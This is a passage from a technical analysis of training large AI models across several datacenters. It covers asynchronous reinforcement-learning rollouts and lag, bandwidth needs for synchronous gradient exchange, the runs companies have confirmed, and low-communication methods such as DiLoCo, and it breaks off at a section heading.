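Cursor's Composer 2, a trillion-parameter model, is the largest of these cases to have gone into a product. Its training job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, and clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts. After each step, the trainer uploaded a few gigabytes of changes to shared cloud storage, and every cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the weights, so the rollout clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer. Some rollout clusters and some machines running the coding environments failed during the run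 without stopping the training job. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model it was built from. That gain includes the effect of further pretraining on code, and a comparison with the starting model can't show whether training at a single site would have done better.

### Learning from old rollouts

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the copies wait while the trainer updates the weights, and the trainer waits while the copies write. *Asynchronous* training keeps both busy. The copies go on generating with the weights they have and switch when new ones arrive. As a result, the trainer learns from rollouts that an older version of the model wrote. This *staleness*, or lag, is the number of updates the trainer has made since it produced the weights behind a rollout:

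lag ≈ (time to deliver weights + time to generate and check rollouts) / time per training step

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with very slow delivery. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the trainer in one cluster and the rollouts on volunteers' machines around the world. Sending out 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, another 29 minutes passed before enough checked rollouts had come back, and the trainer needed 21 minutes per step. The formula gives a lag of (14 + 29) / 21, or about two steps, which is the lag Prime Intellect used.

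Since anyone could contribute, Prime Intellect also had to detect cheating, such as running a smaller model to save money. Each machine submitted a compact record of the model's internal activations, and a trusted machine recomputed a sample of them, up to 100 times faster than the original generation. A laboratory using its own sites can skip these checks.

INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding benchmark, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already undergone. These scores don't isolate the effect of distance either.

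Two smaller experiments do isolate the effect of lag, and they disagree. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as fast as with no lag at all. Ruan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps and then tested it on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Lag allowed | What the trainer sent | Math500 | AIME 2024 |
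|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Changes only | 90.6% | 72.7% |
| 1 step | All weights | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| 2 steps | All weights | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| 4 steps | All weights | 89.0% | 63.0% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from one step to four is about three problems. Math500 scores don't fall further between two steps and four. The table supports keeping the lag short, but it's weak evidence of how much a longer lag lowers scores. The experiment with the smaller model compared rewards during training and limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so it could have missed a decline that appears on harder tests.

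How the trainer treats old rollouts probably matters as much as the lag. INTELLECT-2 calculated the probability of each token with the trainer's weights at the start of the step, as if that version had written the rollout. INTELLECT-3 used *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's influence by

k = p(trainer) / p(generator)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the trainer's current model and the generating model give to the token. If the probability has risen from 20% to 30%, the token counts 1.5 times as much. Very large or small ratios make training unstable, so the team ignored any token with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5. If even one token's ratio fell below 0.00001, they ignored the whole rollout. This also corrects for differences between the two sets of software, which give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Left alone, those differences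 could crash a run after several days.

INTELLECT-3 also updated the copies' weights in the middle of a rollout, so one version of the model might write the beginning of an answer and a later version the end. Without these mid-rollout updates, each step took more than twice as long. The system discarded rollouts written by more than eight versions. In early tests at a lag of eight steps, rewards collapsed under GSPO, one of the algorithms the team tried.

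Unlike its predecessor, INTELLECT-3 trained in a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. It scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, against 84.6 for the model Z.ai made from the same base, so a model trained on rollouts from older weights can still score well. During reinforcement learning, 44 of its servers generated rollouts and 16 trained, and a step took about 1,500 seconds. Moving the 44 servers to another site with a 25-gigabit link would have delayed new weights by 68 seconds, even without compression. This would have added less than a twentieth of a step to the lag the system already tolerated.

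### What still has to stay together

Each copy of a large model needs a tightly linked group of chips. Ye and colleagues put each copy of a mock trillion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, with 66 gigabytes of weights on each. Tensor parallelism between Wisconsin and Atlanta would be even worse for generation than for training. Communication delays would add at least 0.9 seconds per token for an 80-layer model, so a 10,000-token answer would take at least two and a half hours. But 16 chips fill less than a quarter of a modern rack, so a site with only a few racks can hold several copies.

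The trainer needs a larger cluster, because its chips exchange gradients and activations as they do in pretraining. If Reflection had split the 10,500 GPUs in Beam's reinforcement learning run in the same proportion as INTELLECT-3, the trainer would have had about 2,800. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) recommends putting the trainer on a fast network and running the rollouts wherever GPUs are free.

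Agents add a third kind of hardware, the machines on which they use their tools. INTELLECT-3 allowed up to 200 turns per software task and kept more than 20,000 prepared disk images, each containing a code repository. Composer 2 gave every rollout its own virtual machine with a browser and managed hundreds of thousands of them per cluster. It makes sense to keep these machines in the same region as the model, but distance adds fairly little delay. A round trip across the United States takes about 70 milliseconds, so 200 of them add 14 seconds to a task that may last many minutes. Prime Intellect measured a much longer delay inside its own system. When thousands of sandboxes were running, a standard method of starting commands took up to 2.5 seconds per command, which would add more than eight minutes over 200 turns.

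Long rollouts cause more lag than weight delivery does, even at a single site. Cursor reports rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a 300,000-token rollout takes 100 minutes, during which a trainer with INTELLECT-3's step time would make four updates. Delivering a terabyte of weights would add only a fifth of a step to that lag. If the trainer waits for the slowest rollout in each batch, most of the chips sit idle. INTELLECT-3 instead started a new group of rollouts whenever one finished. But a strict limit on lag would mainly discard the longest rollouts, which are often attempts at the hardest tasks.

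Mixing faster and slower chips makes the waiting worse, but a scheduler can reduce the loss. When Ruan and colleagues combined four A100s with four slower L40s, dividing the work according to chip speed gave 26% to 35% higher throughput than dividing it equally.

Rollout machines can also join and leave during training, which makes them cheaper. In *RLBoost* (2025), rollouts run on machines that the cloud company can take back at any time. Each machine fetches the latest weights when it joins, without delaying the trainer or the other machines. Idle serving chips can join in the same way. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system, ROSE, that uses serving GPUs for rollouts, and according to Fireworks AI, Cursor reused its production capacity for Composer 2. Security limits the choice of sites here too, because each site holds a full copy of the newest, unreleased model.

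### How much compute this covers

No leading laboratory publishes the share of its compute that goes to reinforcement learning or data generation.

Training on a token takes three times as many FLOP per active parameter as generating it. Generating data therefore takes as much compute as training on it once if the generating model has three times as many active parameters as the model being trained. INTELLECT-3 comes close to this ratio. Its fine-tuning data held about 220 billion tokens, much of it generated by DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters to INTELLECT-3's 12 billion. If DeepSeek-R1 had generated all of it, that would have taken about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about the same as training on it once. Attempts that failed the checks would add to the compute used for generation.

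Reinforcement learning has grown into the largest part of training for some models. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch assumed that it added 1% to 30% to training compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training on the same base model, GPT-4o, but doesn't give post-training's share of compute. The marketing firm Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model.

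Reinforcement learning runs at lower utilisation than pretraining, so its share of chip time is higher than its share of FLOP. If a model's pretraining and reinforcement learning took equal FLOP, at 25% and 10% utilisation respectively (values within the ranges that Epoch AI assumes), reinforcement learning would take 71% of the chip time.

Roughly 55% of the chip time in Beam's final training could have been at other sites. Its reinforcement learning took 7 million GPU-hours, and its pretraining would have taken about 2.3 million on H100s at 40% utilisation. If the GPUs were comparable, reinforcement learning made up three quarters of the total. Generating rollouts took 73% of the reinforcement learning servers in INTELLECT-3 and about 82% of the FLOP in INTELLECT-2. The 55% estimate assumes INTELLECT-3's proportion. The other 45% of Beam's chip time, for pretraining and the trainer, would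 still have needed a large cluster with a fast network.

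## Can one training run span several datacenters in lockstep?

The 6,000-chip run that fits at neither East nor West could use 3,000 chips at each if the two halves can exchange gradients fast enough. In ordinary *synchronous* training, every copy of the model needs the average of all the gradients before it can start the next step, so a slow link leaves every chip waiting. With enough fibre, the delay is small. NVIDIA split a training job between two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of its speed. Google and OpenAI have trained released models across several datacenters or clusters, but neither has disclosed how far apart they were.

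### The traffic between two sites

Suppose the run trains a mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. At 2 bytes per parameter, its gradient is 2 terabytes. If two sites exchange gradients and average them, 2 terabytes travel in each direction at every step. With M sites, each site in an efficient all-reduce sends 2(M − 1)/M times the gradient's size, which is less than 4 terabytes for any M.

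Whether this is a lot depends on how long a step lasts. A batch of 60 million tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 60 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 6,000 H100s complete in 7.6 seconds at 40% utilisation.

| Link between the sites | Time to send 2 TB | Compared with a 7.6-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 10.7 minutes | 84 times as long |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | Twice as long |
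| 51.2 terabits per second (one fibre pair) | 0.31 seconds | 4% |
| 400 terabits per second (Microsoft's network) | 0.04 seconds | 0.5% |
| 16 petabits per second (Meta, between two regions) | 0.001 seconds | 0.01% |

The 25-gigabit link that was ample for synthetic data and rollouts would leave the chips idle 99% of the time, but one well-equipped fibre pair would be enough for training in lockstep. The figure for a fibre pair comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which assumes that each pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second.

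Distance matters much less than bandwidth here. A signal takes 5.6 milliseconds to travel from Wisconsin to Atlanta, less than a thousandth of the step. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, put the round trip between the American coasts at 43.2 milliseconds and thought that synchronous training would struggle with it. It would if steps lasted a tenth of a second, but that delay is only 0.6% of a 7.6-second step.

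Mixture-of-experts models are harder to split across datacenters than ordinary ones. An ordinary model with 50 billion parameters needs the same arithmetic per token as the model in the example, but its gradient is only 100 gigabytes. The example model's other 950 billion parameters increase the traffic twentyfold but add almost no computation that could run while the data is being sent.

### Sending one sum, and sending it early

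If each copy of the model takes up 150 chips, East and West hold 20 copies each. Sending every copy's gradient across separately would mean 40 terabytes per step in each direction. A *hierarchical all-reduce* avoids this in three stages, as NVIDIA describes:

1. Within each site, the chips add up their gradients, and each chip ends up with a different slice of the site's total.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with the chip that holds the same slice at the other site.
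3. Within each site, the chips share the combined slices, so that every copy gets the full result.

Only the second stage uses the long link between sites, and it sends one gradient per site. NVIDIA's software also keeps a full set of the optimiser's running averages at each site, so these never have to cross the link.

The exchange can also overlap with the backward pass, which takes two thirds of the step, or about 5 seconds. NVIDIA's software cuts the gradient into chunks and sends each one while the chips work on the next. If the exchange fits into those 5 seconds, the chips wait only for the final chunk and the signal's travel time. In principle, a link of 3.2 terabits per second (four 800-gigabit channels) could be fast enough.

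In practice the window is usually shorter, because a copy that processes 1.5 million tokens per step typically splits them into several microbatches and adds up their gradients. The totals become final only during the last microbatch's backward pass. With ten microbatches, that leaves half a second to send them, which requires about 32 terabits per second. One fibre pair can still carry that.

NVIDIA also recommends pipeline parallelism as a method that tolerates long links. East would hold the first half of the layers and West the second half. For a model with a width of 8,192, the activations for 60 million tokens come to about 1 terabyte, and the gradients sent back are the same size. That is half the traffic of data parallelism in this example, but it grows with the batch size, and each microbatch has to cross the link.

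### Batch size limits the number of useful sites

Adding chips to a run shortens each step but doesn't shrink the gradient that the sites must exchange. With 600,000 chips, the same batch would take 0.076 seconds, and the exchange would take more than half that time even at 400 terabits per second.

The laboratory could give the extra chips more text to process in each step. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best direction for the update. Beyond the *critical batch size*, the estimate is already good enough that more text in the same step adds little, so adding copies of the model mostly wastes computation. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens.

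The critical batch size seems to rise roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, according to work that Bergsma and colleagues published in 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 2,000 trillion tokens, which gives 1.1 billion tokens per batch and about 1.8 million steps. A 100-day run would then have 4.8 seconds for each step. By the same rule, a run on 20 trillion tokens could use batches of 110 million tokens, and each step of a 100-day run would last 47 seconds, so an extra tenth of a second for communication would hardly matter.

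### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres

NVIDIA first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle datacenter in Chicago. It then moved half the job to Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of its single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds. Light needs only about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre and back, so the cable route was probably much longer than the straight line, or equipment along it added delay.

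NVIDIA doesn't give the batch size or the link speed, but a rough estimate shows why the loss was so small. If the GPUs were H100s and a batch held 10 million tokens, a step took about 14 seconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient was 680 gigabytes, which a link of 0.6 terabits per second could have carried during the backward pass.

The test is strong evidence for runs of a few thousand chips, such as the one split between East and West, but weaker evidence for runs of several hundred thousand, where steps are shorter and failures more frequent. The test measured speed. In synchronous training, the chips' location shouldn't affect the model's quality, because each update uses the same average gradient as it would at a single site.

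### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI estimated what a far larger run would need. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a datacenter beside each one. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites, which together would hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA GPUs in 51,000 racks.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 100 days at 30% utilisation. Epoch chose pure pretraining as the hardest case. It expects that in practice much of the compute in such a cluster would go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread out.

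Each site processes a share of the batch in proportion to its chips. The sites then pass pieces of the gradient around the ring in both directions, adding their own contributions, until every site has the total. At 16 bits per parameter, 1.15 petabits cross each link. With 6 petabits per second between neighbours, this takes about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. The equipment at each stop adds 28 microseconds, which is negligible with 23 sites but wouldn't be with thousands. Even the smallest site's racks would have a combined network capacity of 44 petabits per second, enough for its two links.

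The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds in a step of nearly 5 seconds. With no overlap at all, the run would take at most 5% longer. The network costs little compared with the rest:

| Item | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Burying 4,800 km of cable at about $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| 120 fibre pairs and their casing | $32 million |
| About 240 switches at each site | $120 million |
| **Network in total** | **$410 million** |
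| Building the datacenters | $90 billion |
| GPU racks | $150 billion |

The network estimate is probably too low. Epoch leaves out amplifiers, which it expects to add less than $5 million, but its list also omits transponders, the devices that put each channel of data onto long-distance fibre. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels with a transponder at each end, or 345,000 transponders for the whole ring. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. That is more than eight times Epoch's total for the network, but less than 4% of the cost of building the datacenters.

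The design depends more heavily on the batch size. The figure of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation, 17 times DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million. If training could not efficiently use more than 63 million, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the same 220-millisecond exchange would lengthen the run by about 80% unless it overlapped with computation. The company would then need much more bandwidth, and the 24 milliseconds of travel time would start to matter too.

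Epoch lists several other drawbacks. Each link adds a point of failure, and checkpointing, scheduling and synchronisation become more complicated. Each site has its own permits and supply of skilled workers, and laying fibre across state lines requires further permits. A single campus can also run any method that works across many sites, while the reverse isn't true, so a company with a single campus will have the advantage if a future training method needs more communication. Epoch therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for, and to split runs only when they need more.

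### Runs that companies have confirmed

Google's report *Gemini* (2023) says that the company trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, in lockstep across several datacenters, using groups of 4,096 TPUs. As Google improved its recovery from failures, *goodput*, the share of time spent on useful training, rose from 85% to 97% for the largest job.

Two years later, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported the same approach with groups of 8,960 newer TPUs, again "distributed across multiple datacenters". Google was still training synchronously, although Patel and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that the largest runs would move away from it.

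"Multiple datacenters" can mean several buildings on one campus. Epoch suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings. Lockwood quotes Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, as saying that the first Gemini was trained across multiple sites with multiple clusters in each, which suggests greater distances. Patel and colleagues describe three Google campuses around Omaha about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. They report that Google's software could already split a synchronous run between campuses in one region. A signal takes less than half a millisecond to travel 50 miles through fibre.

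OpenAI split GPT-4.5's training across clusters because it couldn't get enough chips in one, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whose remarks Lockwood transcribes in *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how far apart the clusters were. A paper on power that Lockwood attributes to the company mentions jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests sites in one region, but the paper doesn't mention GPT-4.5.

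Meta used the first phase of its Prometheus cluster to train its Muse models, including the latest, Muse Wonder. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings at New Albany, Ohio, joined by "miles of fiber" and working as one machine. It doesn't specify how many GPUs or buildings a single Muse run used. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs working in lockstep. In *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), SemiAnalysis expected Prometheus to combine several campuses, some leased, on one network.

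### How Meta joins its buildings

The buildings in Prometheus connect through what Meta calls backend aggregation, a layer of very large switches above each building's own network. The links up to this layer are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5 to 1. One of the GPU systems in Prometheus gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second, so if all these GPUs sent data to other buildings at once, each would get about 180.

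That is still plenty of bandwidth for gradients. If a building has 50,000 GPUs with 180 gigabits per second each, the total is 9 petabits per second, and sending a 2-terabyte gradient would take about 2 milliseconds.

Long cables also need switches with more memory. When a switch runs short of space, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the signal reaches the sender and everything already sent has come through. On an 800-gigabit link, holding this data takes about 100 kilobytes of spare memory for a 100-metre cable and about 100 megabytes for a 100-kilometre one. Meta therefore uses switches with deep buffers for the long links and cheaper ones with shallow buffers inside buildings.

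Meta's engineers connect regions in one of two ways, depending partly on how much fibre is available. They can link each switch to a single switch in the other region, which is simpler to manage, or spread its links over many switches, which limits the damage when one fails. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, add that Meta has built separate regional backbones for even longer distances.

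### Capability that companies have announced

Microsoft has made the most ambitious claims about distance. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some bought years earlier, that lets sites in different states work on one training job. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are about 1,100 kilometres apart, close to the distance in NVIDIA's test. But Microsoft doesn't name any model that it or OpenAI has trained across both. Mark Russinovich, its cloud business's chief technology officer, said nobody had "really run into" the problem of training across regions yet.

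Microsoft also says the design can support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. A model with 200 trillion would have a 400-terabyte gradient, which would take 8 seconds to send at the 400 terabits per second that the company claimed for its whole network in 2025. The run would need long steps, very good overlap between communication and computation, or a faster network. Patel and colleagues assumed a gradient of the same size and 5 petabits per second between campuses in a region, which cuts the time to 0.64 seconds.

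Google Cloud announced in April 2026 that it can connect 134,000 of its latest TPUs in one datacenter, and more than a million across several sites as one training cluster. It did not say how far apart the sites are. Meta plans to extend its clusters to regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

Smaller customers can now rent something similar. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the company joins two datacenters 83 kilometres apart and presents them as a single cluster. The link has 12 strands of fibre, or six pairs. If each pair carried the 51.2 terabits per second that Epoch assumes, the link would carry about 300 terabits per second, more than enough for the trillion-parameter example.

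Equipment makers call this kind of connection "scale-across", as opposed to "scale-up" within a rack and "scale-out" within a datacenter. Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing it for clusters that span regions, according to the Tom's Hardware analysis *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). None of these announcements shows how much speed a frontier-sized run would lose.

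### What the fibre has to deliver

Network engineers usually design long-distance links to deliver error-free data 99.999% of the time, which allows 86 seconds of downtime over a 100-day run. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) used simulations to test whether training needs such a good link. A small neural network tolerated missing 2% of its exchanges, equivalent to two days of a 100-day run. It also needed only 5 bits per number instead of 16. On a simulated 1,000-kilometre link, using 5 bits tripled the number of values sent per second, while relaxing the availability target added just 6%.

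These tolerances probably don't apply to lockstep training of large models. The network had only 22,000 parameters, and its sites trained separately for 50 steps between exchanges, so a missed exchange did little harm. A synchronous run normally stops when a link fails. If each of the 23 links in Epoch's ring worked 98% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 63% of the time. With links that each worked 99.999% of the time, that would rise to 99.98%.

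Reddy's model of the fibre itself is more relevant. In it, one channel carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second over 1,000 kilometres. A fibre pair with 64 such channels would deliver a trillion-parameter gradient in 0.3 seconds, which agrees with the estimate from Epoch's figures.

Some errors are also far more harmful than others. In Reddy's compressed format, every 32 numbers share a scale factor. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated errors in 1% of the other bits, but an error rate of one in a million in the scale factors ended the run. Lockstep training also needs exact delivery because copies of the model that apply slightly different updates gradually diverge. Correcting errors takes little time, however. Epoch expects about one corrupted packet per exchange in its design, and resending it would take about a millisecond.

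### When one site holds up the rest

A single slow chip slows the whole run. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance job whose utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as more chips became slightly slower. Utilisation recovered after engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the job from a checkpoint. A slow site has the same effect. If a cooling problem makes West's chips run 10% slower, East's chips wait for them at every step.

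Sites of different sizes are easier to handle. If East has 100,000 chips and West has 75,000, West can process 75% as much text per step, and the average weights each gradient by the amount of text used to compute it. Engineers could make the same adjustment for a site that is slow for days, but not for a chip that stalls for a few seconds.

Failures become very frequent in large runs. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during Muse Wonder's training, and one per 54,000 after fixes. Even at the better rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 32 minutes, and one on a million GPUs about every 3 minutes. If each restart took 5 minutes, the larger job would get almost nothing done. Meta achieved a goodput of more than 85% in pretraining, but a million GPUs in lockstep would need either much more reliable hardware or a way to keep training without the failed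 parts.

Google's engineers have worked on the second option. Hardware failures interrupted Gemini 2.5's training several times an hour, and the report lists "elasticity", the ability to keep training as the number of chips changes, among its main advances. The same idea can protect a run against losing a site. If the fibre to West breaks, East can continue with a smaller batch, or process the full batch at half the speed. When the link returns, West needs the current parameters and running averages. For the trillion-parameter model, these total about 10 terabytes and take 1.6 seconds to send over one fibre pair. Without elasticity, a break leaves all 6,000 chips idle, at a cost of $12,000 an hour. Tootoonchian said fault tolerance is what OpenAI would need most for a run ten times larger than GPT-4.5's.

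### Power that rises and falls in step

Chips use much less power while they wait than while they compute. In a synchronous run they all wait at the same moments, so a site's power demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Splitting the run makes the swing at each site smaller, but the sites still rise and fall together. Epoch's 23 sites would all be on the grid that serves the eastern United States, and their demand would rise and fall about every 5 seconds. Large grids have natural oscillations with periods of a few seconds, so these synchronized swings could strain the grid more than the same swings at random times.

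Microsoft smooths its power demand at its Atlanta site in three ways. Software gives the chips extra work when activity drops, the GPUs enforce their own power limits, and on-site energy storage absorbs some of the remaining swings. The extra work wastes electricity, and the storage adds to the cost of the building. Overlapping communication with computation also helps because the chips pause for less time.

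### Fibre takes time

Most of the cost of a long-distance cable is digging the trench and getting permits. Patel and colleagues estimate that 1,000 fibre pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than 200. A company that is digging anyway should therefore lay far more fibre than it needs. The cable also needs amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometres, which means 48 to 80 sites on Epoch's ring.

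Spending more money can't speed up a new fibre route very much, because a permit for one county can delay the whole route. Microsoft saved time by reusing fibre it already owned. Many American cities also have spare fibre in the ground, and companies can add channels to an existing fibre pair by changing the equipment at its ends. A laboratory that rents its chips from several suppliers may find that nobody owns a suitable route between two of its sites.

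Oceans are a bigger obstacle because undersea cables often have only 8 to 12 fibre pairs, since each extra pair adds much more to the cost than it does on land. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) describes Meta's plan for the first cable to carry a petabit per second across an ocean, from France to the United States. If a run had the entire cable to itself, the trillion-parameter gradient would take 16 milliseconds to send, plus about 35 to travel some 7,000 kilometres. Each exchange for Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter model would take more than a second, and it would need six such cables to match the links on land. A laboratory without that much fibre has to keep the run on one continent or use a training method that exchanges updates less often.

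## What can training methods that communicate rarely do?

*DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site train its own copy of a model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In published tests with two copies, it worked over links far too slow for lockstep training and produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. Results get worse with more copies, and the tests are thousands of times smaller than a leading laboratory's largest runs.

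### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo in 2023. They adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training one model on many separate devices. A round has four steps:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, using its own optimiser (usually AdamW). Site m ends up with parameters θₘ.
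3. The sites exchange their changes and average them over all M copies: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θₘ − θ).
4. An *outer optimiser* applies the average to the starting parameters. In simplified form, v ← μv + Δ, then θ ← θ + ηv. Every site begins the next round from the new θ.

Here v is the *momentum*, a fading sum of the changes from earlier rounds. The constant μ, usually 0.9, sets how slowly it fades, and η is the outer learning rate. (DiLoCo uses a variant called Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest change more weight.)

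Suppose one parameter starts a round at 0.500, and East moves it to 0.520 while West moves it to 0.510. The average change is 0.015. If the momentum was 0.020, it becomes 0.9 × 0.020 + 0.015 = 0.033. With an outer learning rate of 0.6, the parameter then moves to about 0.520. Averaging the two copies would give 0.515. Momentum moves the parameter further because earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

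Each exchange is as large as one exchange of gradients, so exchanging only every 100 steps (H = 100) cuts average traffic a hundredfold. In the trillion-parameter run split between East and West, each site would send 2 terabytes after every 760 seconds of computing instead of every 7.6. Sending that much over a 25-gigabit link takes 640 seconds, so the chips would sit idle 46% of the time, compared with 99% in lockstep training.

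That still leaves a lot of waiting, because the copies exchange data in one burst and stop computing until it is over. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with 20-second steps. To keep the chips computing half the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 4.3. To keep them computing 95% of the time, the two methods needed 687 and 72, which cut DiLoCo's saving from 75-fold to less than tenfold.

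### Spreading out the exchange

*Streaming DiLoCo*, from 2025, removes most of this waiting. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the sites exchange one fragment at every step. They keep training while a fragment travels, and insert the combined version a few steps later. They also send each number in 4 bits instead of 16.

Using 4-bit numbers reduces a full exchange for the trillion-parameter model to 500 gigabytes. Spreading the exchange over 100 steps requires an average of 5.3 gigabits per second, which a 25-gigabit link can easily carry.

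The numbers sent between sites can be compressed to about 4 bits each, which seems to be the limit. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with different precisions. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%. They also simulated the bandwidth that a 5-billion-parameter model would need between two datacenters. With one-second steps, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required 113 gigabits per second for ordinary training, 1.9 for their streaming method, and 0.49 for that method with 4-bit numbers.

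When communication overlaps with training, a combined fragment arrives after the local copy has changed, which can harm training. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Streaming DiLoCo's developers found almost no harm from delays of up to five steps. A slow link may need a longer delay. One approach applies each average a full round late, which worsens training. Another replaces a site's own share of the old average with its newest change, but then each site applies a slightly different update and the copies drift apart.

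LACCO alternates between two versions of the parameters. The sites train from one version while they exchange the changes from the other, so the exchange can take as long as a full round of training without making them wait, and all copies still apply the same update. LACCO reached a lower loss than the other two approaches, but only in models of up to 0.5 billion parameters with up to 16 copies.

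### How much quality it costs

Charles and colleagues also made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one to eight copies and an exchange every 30 steps. For each combination they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training, so negative numbers favour DiLoCo:

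| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Training a single copy of the model with the outer optimiser did better than ordinary training at every size, even with no other copy to exchange with. The optimiser evidently helps by itself. A laboratory could also use it at a single site, so the effect of splitting a run is better measured against one copy than against ordinary training. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did no worse than one, while four raised the loss by about 0.5%.

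Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. Their results clearly support this up to 2.4 billion parameters, but beyond that size the gap with four copies of the model stayed at about 0.3%. The simplest scaling law they fitted predicted that four copies would do slightly better than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters. But that law also underestimated ordinary training's loss at that size by about 3%, so it is too inaccurate to predict differences this small.

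Making up for a loss 0.3% higher would take roughly 6% to 8% more compute, judging by how quickly loss fell as the models grew. On a run that costs $390 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, that would add $23 million to $31 million. The same money would pay for about 500 kilometres of new buried cable at $53,000 per kilometre, and later runs could use the cable too. A company with a route for the fibre may therefore prefer lockstep training. With only two sites, DiLoCo's measured penalty is zero, so the fibre is harder to justify as a way to save compute.

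Other results are more favourable to DiLoCo. Cutting exchanges from one every 30 steps to one every 300 raised the loss only slightly, and by less in larger models. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the best overall batch size by about a quarter. Bigger batches let more chips share a run, so DiLoCo eases one of the limits on lockstep training.

The method requires researchers to tune the outer learning rate and H as well as the usual settings. The best outer learning rate depended on H and the number of copies but hardly at all on model size, so a laboratory can find it with little compute by testing small models.

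### Why more copies make it harder

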